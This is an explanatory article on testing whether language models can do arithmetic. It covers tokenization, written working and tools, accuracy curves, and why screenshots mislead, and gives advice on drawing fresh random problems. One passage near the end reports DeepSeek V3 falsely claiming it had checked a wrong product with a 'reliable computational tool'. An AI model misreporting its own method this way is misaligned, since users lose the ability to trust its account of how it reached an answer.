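# How to test whether a language model can do arithmetic

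## What "can do arithmetic" means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Developers adjust its billions of numerical parameters until it predicts well what comes next in a huge collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Any skill these models have with numbers comes from training, because nobody programs the rules of multiplication into them as an engineer does with a pocket calculator. Arithmetic is easy to test because every problem has one right answer, which a line of ordinary code can compute.

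"Doing arithmetic" covers several different tasks, and a language model can be good at one and bad at another. This partly explains an apparent contradiction in *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), which lists open research problems in mathematics that language models have recently helped to resolve but also calls the models notoriously unreliable at arithmetic.

### How a model produces an answer

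Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word, a comma or a few digits. Different models split the same number differently. Loeber's *Everything we know about LLMs doing Arithmetic* shows 483,647 split into seven tokens, one for each digit and one for the comma, and also into two, "483," and "647". According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 4827 becomes 482 and 7. Google's Gemma 3 makes each digit a separate token.

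Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process. The temperature setting, T, controls how much chance affects the pick. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). With two candidates scoring 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% at 0.5. As T approaches zero, this becomes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the top-scoring token. Greedy decoding removes chance from the pick, but the top-scoring token can still be wrong.

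The product of 4,827 × 6,391 is 30,849,357. People multiplying on paper work from the units upward and find the leading digits last, but a model that writes only the answer has to start with them. If its tokens hold three digits, the first one must be 308. Rounding the problem to 4,800 × 6,400 gives 30,720,000, which begins with 307, so even a good estimate would get the first token wrong.

Written working, in which the model writes intermediate steps before the answer, gets around this. Each step becomes part of the text the model reads when it picks the next token, so the text serves as scratch paper. Researchers also call this chain of thought, or reasoning, and some products hide it from the user.

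Two people who say they tested the same model may have tested different things, because one may have used the bare model and the other a chat product built on it. A developer can send a prompt to a bare model through a programming interface and control the temperature, the length of the output and the tools available. A chat product adds the company's own instructions, which the user usually never sees. It also sets a default amount of written working and often includes a calculator or a code interpreter, a tool that runs code the model writes. Bolton and colleagues note that production models often use tools for larger calculations.

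### Three abilities

**Answering at once** means giving the answer without written working. The tester types "4827 × 6391 =" and leaves room for only one number. Bolton and colleagues tested five small open models this way, with greedy decoding and at most ten tokens of output. On 16,991 products, from one digit by one digit up to three by four, the best model got 60.8% right and the worst 25.0%. The task is hard because the model has to keep track of partial results without writing them down. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes models with two to twelve layers that, after standard training, multiplied two four-digit numbers with less than 1% accuracy. Large models do much better. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, find that GPT-5.5 without written working correctly answers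 about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes.

**Answering after written working.** Now the model may split the problem up:

- 4,827 × 6,000 = 28,962,000
- 4,827 × 300 = 1,448,100
- 4,827 × 90 = 434,430
- 4,827 × 1 = 4,827

The four lines add up to 30,849,357. The model still has to answer each small problem at once, and it can make a mistake in the final addition, but each step is much easier than the whole problem. The benefit of working in steps was clear in 2024, when the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication, while o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, struggled with numbers beyond nine digits. The score also depends on how much working the tester allows.

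**Answering with a tool.** The model writes something like `print(4827 * 6391)`, a code interpreter does the multiplication and returns 30849357, and the model copies the number into its reply. The model still has to call the tool when it would help, write the right expression and copy the result correctly, and it can fail at any of these steps. Bie and colleagues gave long additions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, with and without code execution. Accuracy fell markedly as the numbers grew when the model couldn't run code, but held up much better when it could. The remaining errors with code execution came from the model not using the tool or miscopying its output.

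Answering with a tool may be the ability that matters to someone who only wants the right number, but it is little evidence of the other two abilities. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) observes that reliance on tools increasingly overshadows research on what models can calculate by themselves. Studying what a model can calculate by itself requires a tool-free condition, which is a run where the model cannot call any outside program, with logs to confirm this.

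### Accuracy is a curve

Under each of these conditions, the score depends on the operation and the size of the numbers. Bie and colleagues gave each model 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Without code execution, all the models they tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The decline was uneven for GPT-5, which did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, where the digits divide evenly into its tokens.

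As numbers get longer, accuracy drops sooner on multiplication than on addition. *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with MathGLM, a model trained only on arithmetic. At five digits, GPT-4 got 94.1% of additions right and none of the multiplications.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) covers a more recent model. It measures the difficulty of a product by its "arithmetic load", the total number of digits in both operands times the number of digits that are not zero. For 4,827 × 6,391 that is 8 × 8 = 64. It then models the chance of a correct answer with a logistic curve, 1/(1 + exp(−(a + bC))), where C is the load. For GPT-5.4 with typed numerals, a is 11.08 and b is −0.161, so the curve crosses 50% at a load of 68.6. The last column below applies this formula to operands without zeros,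 so it is a smoothed estimate, while the other two columns are direct measurements.

| Digits in each operand | GPT-4 (2023) | MathGLM, 2 billion parameters (2023) | GPT-5.4 (2026), fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 30.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 94.9% | about 68% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 89.9% | under 1% |

The claim that a language model can do arithmetic is testable only if it specifies the operation, the range of digits, the conditions and the share of correct answers that counts as a pass. Almost anyone would say that GPT-5.4 can multiply three-digit numbers but not five-digit ones. A test can support or refute the more specific claim that it "multiplies two three-digit numbers, without tools, at least 99% of the time".

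Some 2026 models stay accurate beyond the point where accuracy drops in the table. Balter and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100 and began to make them only around 360, which corresponds to a product of two ten-digit numbers. It also produced at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models, so it probably did far more written working. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) is an informal check that gave dozens of models seven multiplication problems, five times each. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including those for a product of two nine-digit numbers. Seven problems are a small sample, but the results do show that the steep drop in accuracy now comes at larger numbers.

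### Word problems test something else

Many well-known mathematics tests for language models consist of word problems. Suppose a factory packs 6,391 screws into each of 4,827 boxes, and the model must find the total. It has to read the story, identify the problem as multiplication, and then multiply. Balter and colleagues point out that a single mark for the final answer mixes these skills, so a wrong answer could come from misreading, bad planning or bad arithmetic.

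Setting up a calculation and carrying it out are skills that can be tested separately. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) divides a word problem into a question, an expression and an answer. It calls getting from the question to the expression "abstract formulation" and getting from the expression to the answer "arithmetic computation". One of its tests asks the model only to write the expression, and another gives the model the expression and asks it only to calculate the answer.

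Yang and colleagues trained a version of MathGLM on Chinese primary-school problems and marked its expressions and answers separately. When trained to give answers directly, the model got 71.4% of the expressions right but only 41.2% of the answers, so it lost about 30 points in calculation. After training on step-by-step solutions, it got 69.1% of the expressions and 58.7% of the answers right. It had not become better at reading the problems, so the gain came from calculation. Misunderstood questions stood out among the remaining errors. The answer scores alone would not have shown which of the two skills had changed.

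### How many errors are too many?

People disagree about the threshold, and the MathGLM paper set off one of the clearer exchanges. Yang and colleagues wrote that, with enough training data, a model of 2 billion parameters could do multi-digit arithmetic with "almost 100% accuracy". They trained it on 50 million worked expressions. On 9,592 test expressions, many of which combined several operations, it scored 93.0% when it wrote out steps and 40.8% when it had to give the result directly. The steps separate one operation from the next but do not break up a single multiplication. One training example goes from 1912 × 6800 to 13001600 in a single step.

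Most numbers in the training data had five digits or fewer. Yang and colleagues then added 50,000 examples with numbers of up to twelve digits and tested the model again on mixed operations. It scored 85.2% at five digits, 67.7% at eight and 41.1% at twelve.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought these results refuted the paper's title. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) wrote that hitting 70% would be great for free throws in basketball, but that in multiplication there is "no partial credit for coming close". A pocket calculator would score 100% in every row. Marcus also concluded from the decline that the model had learned resemblances between problems and not the procedure, since it does well near its training examples and worse further away.

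Marcus misread one figure, presenting 85.2% as the score for five-digit multiplication when the test mixed operations. The score for multiplication alone is 89.9%, as in the table above. This gives little support to the paper's "almost 100%" and does not undermine his argument, because a calculator would not get one in ten problems wrong.

*Studies of Human Error Rate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposing view. It argues that if errors showed a lack of understanding, they would rule out human understanding too, and it cites an estimated human error rate of about 1.5% for five-digit multiplication. Someone can know long multiplication and still forget to carry a one. Marcus replied in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025) that people invented calculators precisely because they make such mistakes, and that human mistakes in carrying don't excuse a machine's.

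Accuracy that falls as calculations get longer does not by itself show whether a model can do arithmetic, because occasional slips also produce this pattern. If a calculation has n steps and each fails independently with probability p, the answer is right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a slip rate of 1%, this probability is 86% for 15 steps and 37% for 100. Bie and colleagues found that one common error in long additions, a wrong carry in a borderline column, roughly follows this pattern. They also found an error that looks much less like a slip, in which the model shifts one of the two numbers sideways by one or more digits before adding.

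The same formula gives a rough check on the table. Multiplying two d-digit numbers on paper takes d² single-digit products. If those were the only steps, GPT-4's scores would imply an error rate of 0.15% per step at two digits and 12% at three. A person who knows the method would not make errors eighty times as often per step because the numbers have one more digit, so GPT-4 in 2023 most likely had no general method when it answered immediately. MathGLM's implied rate also rises, from about 0.03% at two digits to 0.2% at three and 0.4% at five. Its rate isn't constant either, but it is much closer to what we would expect from a person who knows the method and sometimes makes mistakes.

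The human standard is also hard to apply because people vary so much. In *Do Exact Calculation and Computation Estimation Reflect the Same Skills?*, Ganor-Stern (2018) gave 25 college students two-digit multiplications to solve on paper, without a calculator or a time limit, and they got 62% right. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model tested by Bolton and colleagues, scored 66.6% on products of up to two digits by two, answering at once. It would meet a standard set by those students but fall far short of one set by the people behind the 1.5% estimate.

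By Marcus's standard, a model passes if it matches a calculator, getting every answer right at any length, including lengths it never saw in training. No finite test can prove that a model meets this standard, but one confirmed error is enough to fail it. Others would pass a model that makes errors no more often than careful people working under the same conditions, provided that its accuracy does not collapse when the numbers get slightly longer. A tester who uses this human standard has to specify which people and which conditions. Someone who plans to rely on the answers without checking them has good reason to use Marcus's standard. The human standard suits testing whether the model has learned a method at all, where the pattern of the errors matters as much as their number.

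## Why a single prompt or a shared screenshot proves little

Most people who judge a model's arithmetic type a sum into a chat window, look at the answer and perhaps post a screenshot, without ever specifying a range of digits or a pass mark. Even a genuine screenshot is weak evidence, because it shows one answer to one question, and somebody chose to share it.

### One answer is one draw

Chat products usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, users passed around equations such as 5.9 = x + 5.11, where x is 0.79. In *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant ran this equation 50 times on each of four models in the GPT-5 family. The model gpt-5-chat-latest got it right 4 times. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort (the setting that controls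 how much written working a model may produce) got it right 47 times, and two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, got it right every time. At those rates, someone who ran the equation only once would have a 6% chance of deciding that GPT-5 couldn't subtract, or an 8% chance of deciding that gpt-5-chat-latest could.

A single answer adds little evidence about a model's accuracy. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gets 95% or 60% of some kind of sum right. A correct answer has a probability of 0.95 if the model is 95% accurate and 0.60 if it is 60% accurate, so it favours the higher figure by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. A tester who began by thinking the two equally likely should now see a 61% chance that the model is 95% accurate. A wrong answer is stronger evidence, favouring the lower figure by 0.40/0.05, or 8 to 1, but even a model that is 95% accurate gets one sum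 in twenty wrong on average.

Even a very accurate model gives many wrong answers if enough people use it. At 99.9% accuracy, a million questions produce about 1,000 wrong answers. Any of these could appear in a genuine screenshot, and nobody could tell from it whether the model fails once in a thousand tries or half the time.

Chance affects formal tests too. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) criticise benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that take a single random answer to each question, because the resulting scores are unreliable. A single answer to a single question is even less reliable.

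### Which answers people share

The answers that circulate online are a biased sample of what models produce. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a discussion from the time of OpenAI's 2020 model, describes how users retry until they get a reply they like and keep the boring results to themselves, and how readers then pass on the most interesting of what remains. Retrying alone can make a weak model look strong. If a model gets a sum right 20% of the time, a user who tries up to ten times has an 89% chance of getting a correct answer to show.

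That discussion was mostly about impressive results, but one commenter added that "critics like to share bad samples even more". This is only an impression, but it is plausible for easy arithmetic, since few people are surprised when a computer subtracts correctly. Suppose that 100,000 people ask a model the same sum and it answers 99% of them correctly. If one in ten people who get a wrong answer post it, and one in a thousand who get a right answer do, the public sees 100 failures and 99 successes, and the model seems to be right only about half the time.

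### The sum may be famous or unusually hard

An arithmetic question usually goes viral because a model got it wrong, so viral questions are likely to be harder for models than others of their kind. In July 2024, TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reported that the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger had confused several chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Chatbots from Baidu and Tencent got it right.

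*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on a similar question, "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" The result depended on the text around the question. The model was wrong in all 1,000 runs when the question and the space for the answer were labeled "Q" and "A", but right in all 1,000 when the question simply ended with the word "Answer". It nearly always failed in its own chat format, although the paper gives the error rate as 100% in one place and 95% in another. Sandoval set the temperature to zero, so the difference between formats is more informative than the thousand repeats, which add little to the first run.

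Sandoval also tried other pairs of decimals. The model compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9 and 3.4 with 3.25 correctly in both the labelled and the plain format. It failed on 10.9 and 10.11 in the labelled format and gave an unclear answer in the plain one. Five pairs are too few to estimate how well this model compares decimals in general. A user who tried only 8.7 and 8.12 would have seen no error, while one who copied the viral pair into the chat format would almost certainly have seen one.

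Small changes to the prompt similarly affected how gpt-5-chat-latest handled the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11. *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve* reports that the model solved it about 45% of the time when the prompt was on one line and about 10% of the time when the same words were spread over three. The model also got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right. The extra zero doesn't change the value, so the unequal number of decimal places probably caused the error. A screenshot of the wrong answer would support a claim about decimals of unequal length, but not one about subtraction in general.

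A problem that has gone viral is also less useful for testing later models. Web pages explaining why 9.9 is bigger than 9.11 can end up in training data, so a later model may answer correctly because it has memorized the explanation. Viral failures can still suggest what to test. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started with a collection of them and then wrote new problems.

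### Hints from the person asking

Many screenshots show a model getting a sum wrong and then correcting itself. TechNode reported that ChatGPT and Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot, chose the right number between 9.11 and 9.9 after users added "in terms of numerical value". The clarification is reasonable, because 9.11 does come after 9.9 in software versions. But it also signals that the user was unhappy with the first answer, which gives away the right one when there are only two options. If users objected only to wrong answers, a program that picked one of the two numbers at random and switched after any objection would always end with the right answer, without ever comparing the numbers.

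Psychologists met this problem in the early 1900s, when the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited Hans, a horse that seemed to add, read and tell the date by tapping a hoof. Hans passed many public demonstrations, and in 1904 a commission that included a circus manager and a zoo director found no trickery. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Pfungst, reports tests in which the questioner did not know the answer. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that nobody present knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. After each trial they repeated the problem with both men knowing both numbers, and Hans got 29 of 31 right. When Hans had to read numbers from cards, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time if the questioner did not.

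Hans took his cues from his questioners' movements. They unintentionally leaned forward a little after asking, which started him tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped him. When large blinders kept the questioner out of his sight, Hans got only 2 of 35 answers right.

Pfungst did not accept the single failures people had seen earlier as evidence either, because Hans might have been tired or confused by the unfamiliar set-up. Pfungst repeated each problem under both conditions, and Hans's success on the same problem moments later ruled out those explanations.

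A user's follow-up questions, requests to check a particular step and complaints about the first answer can all give a language model information it lacked. A tester can prevent this by starting a new conversation for each problem, fixing the wording in advance and marking only the first answer.

Users can also misjudge whether a hint worked. In *GPT-5 fails a very simple math question*, another forum thread, the first poster reports that GPT-5 answered x = −0.2 for 5.10 + x = 5.9. In a reply, a user recommends a longer prompt that asks for step-by-step working and a check by substitution, and says it produced 0.79. The correct answer is 0.8. That user may have typed 5.11 instead of 5.10, which would make 0.79 correct, but then the two prompts contained different equations.

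### Unknown version and settings

"GPT-5" in a caption could refer to any of the models in the 50-run comparison, whose scores on one equation ranged from 8% to 100%. Naming the product may not narrow this down much. UNU's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes giving GPT-5 the equation 10.9 = x + 10.11 in Microsoft 365, a suite of office software. "Work" mode gave −0.21 instead of the correct 0.79, and "Web" mode gave a different result. The modes may have different settings, but with only one try in each, the difference could also be chance.

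People often wonder which version of a model they used only after a surprising result. In February 2026 a blogger at Computational Complexity (2026), a computer science blog, asked ChatGPT for all solutions to a puzzle and found that it had missed some. The blogger had read that AI could solve problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, and wondered how both could be true. One guess was that the reports concerned a different system from the free ChatGPT. That guess is sensible, but one exchange cannot test it.

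A screenshot of a chat can leave out the exact model, the reasoning effort, the user's saved instructions, earlier messages and any call to a calculator. Without these details, nobody else can repeat the test. This problem has existed since the public first got access to these models. Commenters in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that offered GPT-3 as one of its models, sometimes selected a different model and still described the output as GPT-3's.

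### What one answer can establish

One confirmed error refutes the claim that a model never fails, but not a claim of 99% accuracy, which allows for one failure in a hundred. Confirming the error requires working out the right answer with exact arithmetic and keeping the full text that the model received.

The value of one correct answer depends on how easily the model could have guessed it. Guessing gets "Which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11?" right half the time. The product of two random nine-digit numbers is much harder to guess because it has 17 or 18 digits. Rounding might give the first four, and multiplying the last digits of the two numbers gives the final one, but the chance of guessing the remaining twelve or more is at most one in a trillion. The model is also very unlikely to have memorized the product, since there are about 400 quadrillion such pairs and training text could contain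 only a tiny fraction of them.

If the whole product is right, something multiplied the numbers. The model may have done it, with or without hidden written working, or a code interpreter may have, and the answer would look the same. One right answer also doesn't show how often the model would succeed on other pairs.

### An informal test in full

A list of problems is better than a single prompt, but a short list also has weaknesses. S. Anand's multiplication test (published under the username sanand0) is a useful example because Anand published the problems and results and later corrected a mistake in the test. In May 2025, Anand gave 50 models the same seven multiplications, with one mark for each. The table shows how many models Anand marked right, with the results of two OpenAI models for comparison.

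| Problem | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | Models right, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | right | right | 48 |
| 123 × 456 | right | right | 43 |
| 1,234 × 5,678 | right | right | 33 |
| 12,345 × 6,789 | right | wrong | 29 |
| 123,456 × 789,012 | right | right | 12 |
| 1,234,567 × 8,901,234 | wrong | wrong | 5 |
| 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 | wrong | wrong | 0 |

The overall decline in the last column is believable, but comparisons between individual models are much less secure. sanand0 noted that GPT-4.1 mini "beat" GPT-4.1, the larger model, by five to four. The difference is one multiplication, 12,345 × 6,789, which GPT-4.1 missed even though it got the longer one after it right. If each model had a 50% chance of solving that problem, the smaller one would come out ahead on it a quarter of the time. Seven of the 50 models missed a product and then got a longer one right, as one would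 expect if chance or familiarity with particular problems affected many of the results.

The model may well have seen these problems in training. Schoolchildren learn 12 × 12 by heart, and every other problem uses digits in counting order, forwards or backwards. People like to type such numbers into calculators and write about the results, so these products probably appear in training data more often than products of random numbers of the same length.

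The zero in the last row has a separate problem, an error in the answer key. sanand0 had computed the expected answer in the programming language JavaScript. JavaScript's ordinary numbers have 53 bits of precision, so they can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³ − 1, or 9,007,199,254,740,991. The correct product, 121,932,631,112,635,269, is more than 13 times as large, and at that size JavaScript can store only multiples of 16. It therefore rounds the product to 121,932,631,112,635,264 and prints it as 121,932,631,112,635,260.

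The last digit in this key was wrong, so a marker that required every digit to match would have rejected the exact product. Five OpenAI models that produce written working, including o3 and o4-mini, got the first six problems right and were marked wrong only on this one, which some of them may have solved. Anand corrected the key in June 2026 but did not run the older models again, so we can't tell whether the 2025 finding that no model could do the nine-digit multiplication was right.

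The June 2026 update covers 67 models. Its five tries per problem protect against a single lucky or unlucky answer, but a total out of 35 doesn't show how a model's errors were spread across the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30, so it could have failed one problem every time or five problems once each, which would mean different things about its arithmetic. The score is also lower than Balter and colleagues' results would suggest. The hardest of Anand's products has an arithmetic load of 324, below the level at which Balter and colleagues saw the model's first errors. The two tests may have used different versions of the model or allowed different amounts of written working.

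One of the 2025 transcripts also shows why a model's own account of its method is poor evidence. DeepSeek V3 got several conflicting results for 1,234,567 × 8,901,234, then wrote that it had cross-checked them with a "reliable computational tool" and settled on 10,989,343,694,778. sanand0 describes the tool as a hallucination. The correct product is 10,989,169,755,678, which first differs from the model's answer at the sixth digit.

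## Choosing the problems

A person chose the seven multiplication problems in sanand0's test, but a short program can generate as many problems as the tester can run. It draws numbers at random and computes the right answers with exact arithmetic. The tester still has to specify what kind of numbers to draw, and that choice alone can move a model's score from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

### Fix the length first

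Suppose the claim concerns products of numbers with up to six digits. If each operand is drawn from 1 to 999,999 with equal probability, about 90% of the operands will have six digits, because 900,000 of those numbers do. About 9% will have five digits and 0.9% will have four. Only about one pair in a million will consist of two numbers with three digits or fewer. GPT-5.4, which by its fitted curve gets 99.5% of three-digit products right, would score close to zero on this test, and nobody could tell from the result that it can multiply at all.

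The tester first chooses a length of d digits, then draws numbers uniformly at random from 10^(d−1) to 10^d − 1, which for four digits means 1,000 to 9,999. In Python, this is `random.randint(10**(d-1), 10**d - 1)`. The tester draws the same number of problems at each length and reports a separate score for each.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) follows this method, with 100 additions at each of seven lengths from 5 to 35 digits. It also rejects any pair that has already come up, in either order. This rule matters most for short numbers. There are only 81 multiplication problems with two nonzero one-digit numbers, so 100 draws must repeat some of them. It makes more sense to use the complete set, as Bolton and colleagues did for problems up to two digits by two digits.

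Testing a narrow range of lengths can also reverse a comparison. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 on a mix of number tasks, including arithmetic, comparison and digit counting, in a shorter and a longer range. With minimal reasoning, the model got 92.5% of the shorter tasks and 63.4% of the longer ones right. With high reasoning, it got 86.4% and 85.0%. Someone who tested only the shorter range would have concluded that more written working makes the model worse.

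### Carries, zeros and unequal lengths

Additions of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. The sum 54,321 + 45,678 = 99,999 involves no carries. Adding 45,679 instead produces a carry in the units column that runs through every other column, and the answer is 100,000. A model that writes the leading digit first has to account for all of these carries before it writes anything.

Randomly drawn additions rarely have very few or very many carries. Only about 4% of random five-digit additions have no carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) therefore uses a set of two-, four- and six-digit additions balanced by the number of carries. A balanced set is better for testing whether carries cause the errors. But its average score doesn't estimate how the model would do on random sums, so testers should report which kind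 of set they used.

Long chains of carries are so rare that a random test can miss them. An incoming carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens in about one column in ten, so the chance of five such columns in a row at any given place is one in 100,000. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen models, in ten separate sessions. All ten results got every problem right in a test with 100 random additions at each length from 1 to 30 digits. Yet according to the session reports, a run of five to eight columns summing to 9, depending on the session, can make the procedure fail. A random test of this size has only about a 27% chance of including even one run of five. Testers who want to cover such cases have to construct them and score them separately.

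Zeros make multiplication problems easier. Changing 4,827 × 6,391 to 4,827 × 6,000 lowers the arithmetic load from 64 to 40, which raises GPT-5.4's predicted accuracy from about 68% to 99% on the curve fitted by Balter and colleagues. About 47% of random pairs of four-digit numbers contain at least one zero. Balter and colleagues controlled the zeros with templates that fix their positions, such as a non-zero digit, a zero and another non-zero digit. A simpler method is to draw numbers at random, record how many non-zero digits each problem has, and split the scores by that count afterwards.

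Most published tests of addition use numbers of equal length. But a claim that a model adds "numbers of up to 20 digits" also covers adding a 20-digit number and a 3-digit one, where the model has to work out which digits belong in the same column. Testing this claim requires setting the length of each number separately and putting the longer number first in half of the problems.

### Fresh problems

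Contamination means that test problems or their answers appeared in the model's training data, so the model may recall an answer without calculating it. Drawing problems at random is a good defence when there are many possible problems, such as the 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers or the 810 billion of six-digit numbers. But there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a large model's training data may well include all of them, so even a new draw cannot rule out recall at that length.

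Developers can search their own training data for the test problems. Brown, Mann and colleagues did this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They looked for their 2,000 three-digit test additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. They found 2 of their 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 got about 80% of the additions right when the prompt included solved examples, so copied answers could explain very little of its score. This kind of search misses the same sum in a table or with the operands swapped.

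Dalton was able to run a similar check on Olmo-3 in 2026 because the model's developers had published its later training data. The four- and six-digit test problems had little exact overlap with that data. Dalton notes that the problems might still have appeared in the earlier training data, or that the model might have learned general patterns from similar sums.

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to rely on new problems. A tester can generate these at random after the model's release and publish the random seed (the number that starts the generator) with the results, so that anyone can recreate the same set.

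Problems written by hand need more protection, because there are fewer of them. Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of their 544 prompts private. They included a prompt only if at least one model on a panel had failed it. Such a set is useful for studying known weaknesses, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model gets an ordinary sum wrong, and only 12 of the prompts test basic arithmetic.

### 10,000 additions per model

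*AI-rithmetic*, a February 2026 study by Bie and colleagues at Google, is a useful example of a large random test. It used 100 additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 for each of seven configurations. These were six models from 2025 or earlier and a second run of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a code interpreter. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer."

The drop in accuracy on long numbers left thousands of wrong answers, enough to look for patterns. Two were especially common.

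In a **misalignment** error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by one or more digit places. For example, the sum of 482,763 and 151,208 is 633,971. If the second number is shifted one place to the right, the model in effect adds 4,827,630 and 151,208, and its answer begins 497883. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment if at least its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this check about 0.002% of the time.

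**Close carries** occur next to a column that adds up to 9, just too little for a carry, or 10, just enough for one. In 38 + 52 the units add up to 10, so the answer is 90, but a model that overlooks the carry gives an answer starting with 8. In 38 + 51 the units add up to 9, so the answer is 89, but a model that carries anyway gives an answer starting with 9. Bie and colleagues checked whether the first wrong digit from the left was off by one in the way that such a mistake would produce.

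The table shows what share of each model's errors fit at least one of the two patterns.

| Model | Errors that fit | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments. Some models also produced "runaway" answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and sometimes thousands of digits long.

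GPT-5's three-digit tokens probably explain why it did better on numbers whose length is divisible by three. The token 763 stands for 763 ones in 482763, which splits into 482 and 763, but for 763 tens in 4827639, which splits into 482, 763 and 9. When the length is a multiple of three, every token has three digits, so a token can only stand for a number of ones, thousands, millions and so on.

Other models fit this explanation. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also appear to use three-digit tokens, and their misalignment errors rose and fell with the same period of three. They typically slipped by three places, or one full token. The models with one-digit tokens did not show this pattern and usually slipped by one place. They made more misalignment errors, however, so Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help and that the problem comes from mixing token lengths. A test should therefore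 include neighbouring lengths, because additions of 30, 60 and 90 digits alone would have made GPT-5 look better than it was.

A model's accuracy on additions with close carries roughly follows the formula for independent slips, (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is now the number of close carries in an addition and p is the chance of failing at each one. About 20% of columns are close carries, so a 75-digit addition typically has 15. If the model gets 80% of those additions right, p is about 1.5%. The formula then predicts about 94% accuracy on 20-digit additions, which typically have 4 close carries, and 74% on 100-digit additions, which typically have 20.

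Fitting one parameter to one accuracy figure proves nothing, so Bie and colleagues tested a further prediction. If slips are independent and each close carry has a chance p of causing one, the chance of getting exactly i close carries right before the first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. They selected additions with exactly 15 close carries and counted how often the first error fell at each one, leaving out answers with other kinds of error. The counts were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, near the units end of the number.

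### Results from late 2026

The strongest models have since become much more accurate. Mohsenvand (*Sketchpad*, 2026) tested ten language models on 31 October 2026 with 220 random problems, 20 at each length. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of two numbers with 2 to 20 digits each. The commercial models ran at high reasoning effort with up to 32,768 tokens of output. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 20 at some lengths, and the total.

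| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 10 digits | Products, 20 digits | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 199 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 19 | 5 | 156 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 149 |
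| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 121 |

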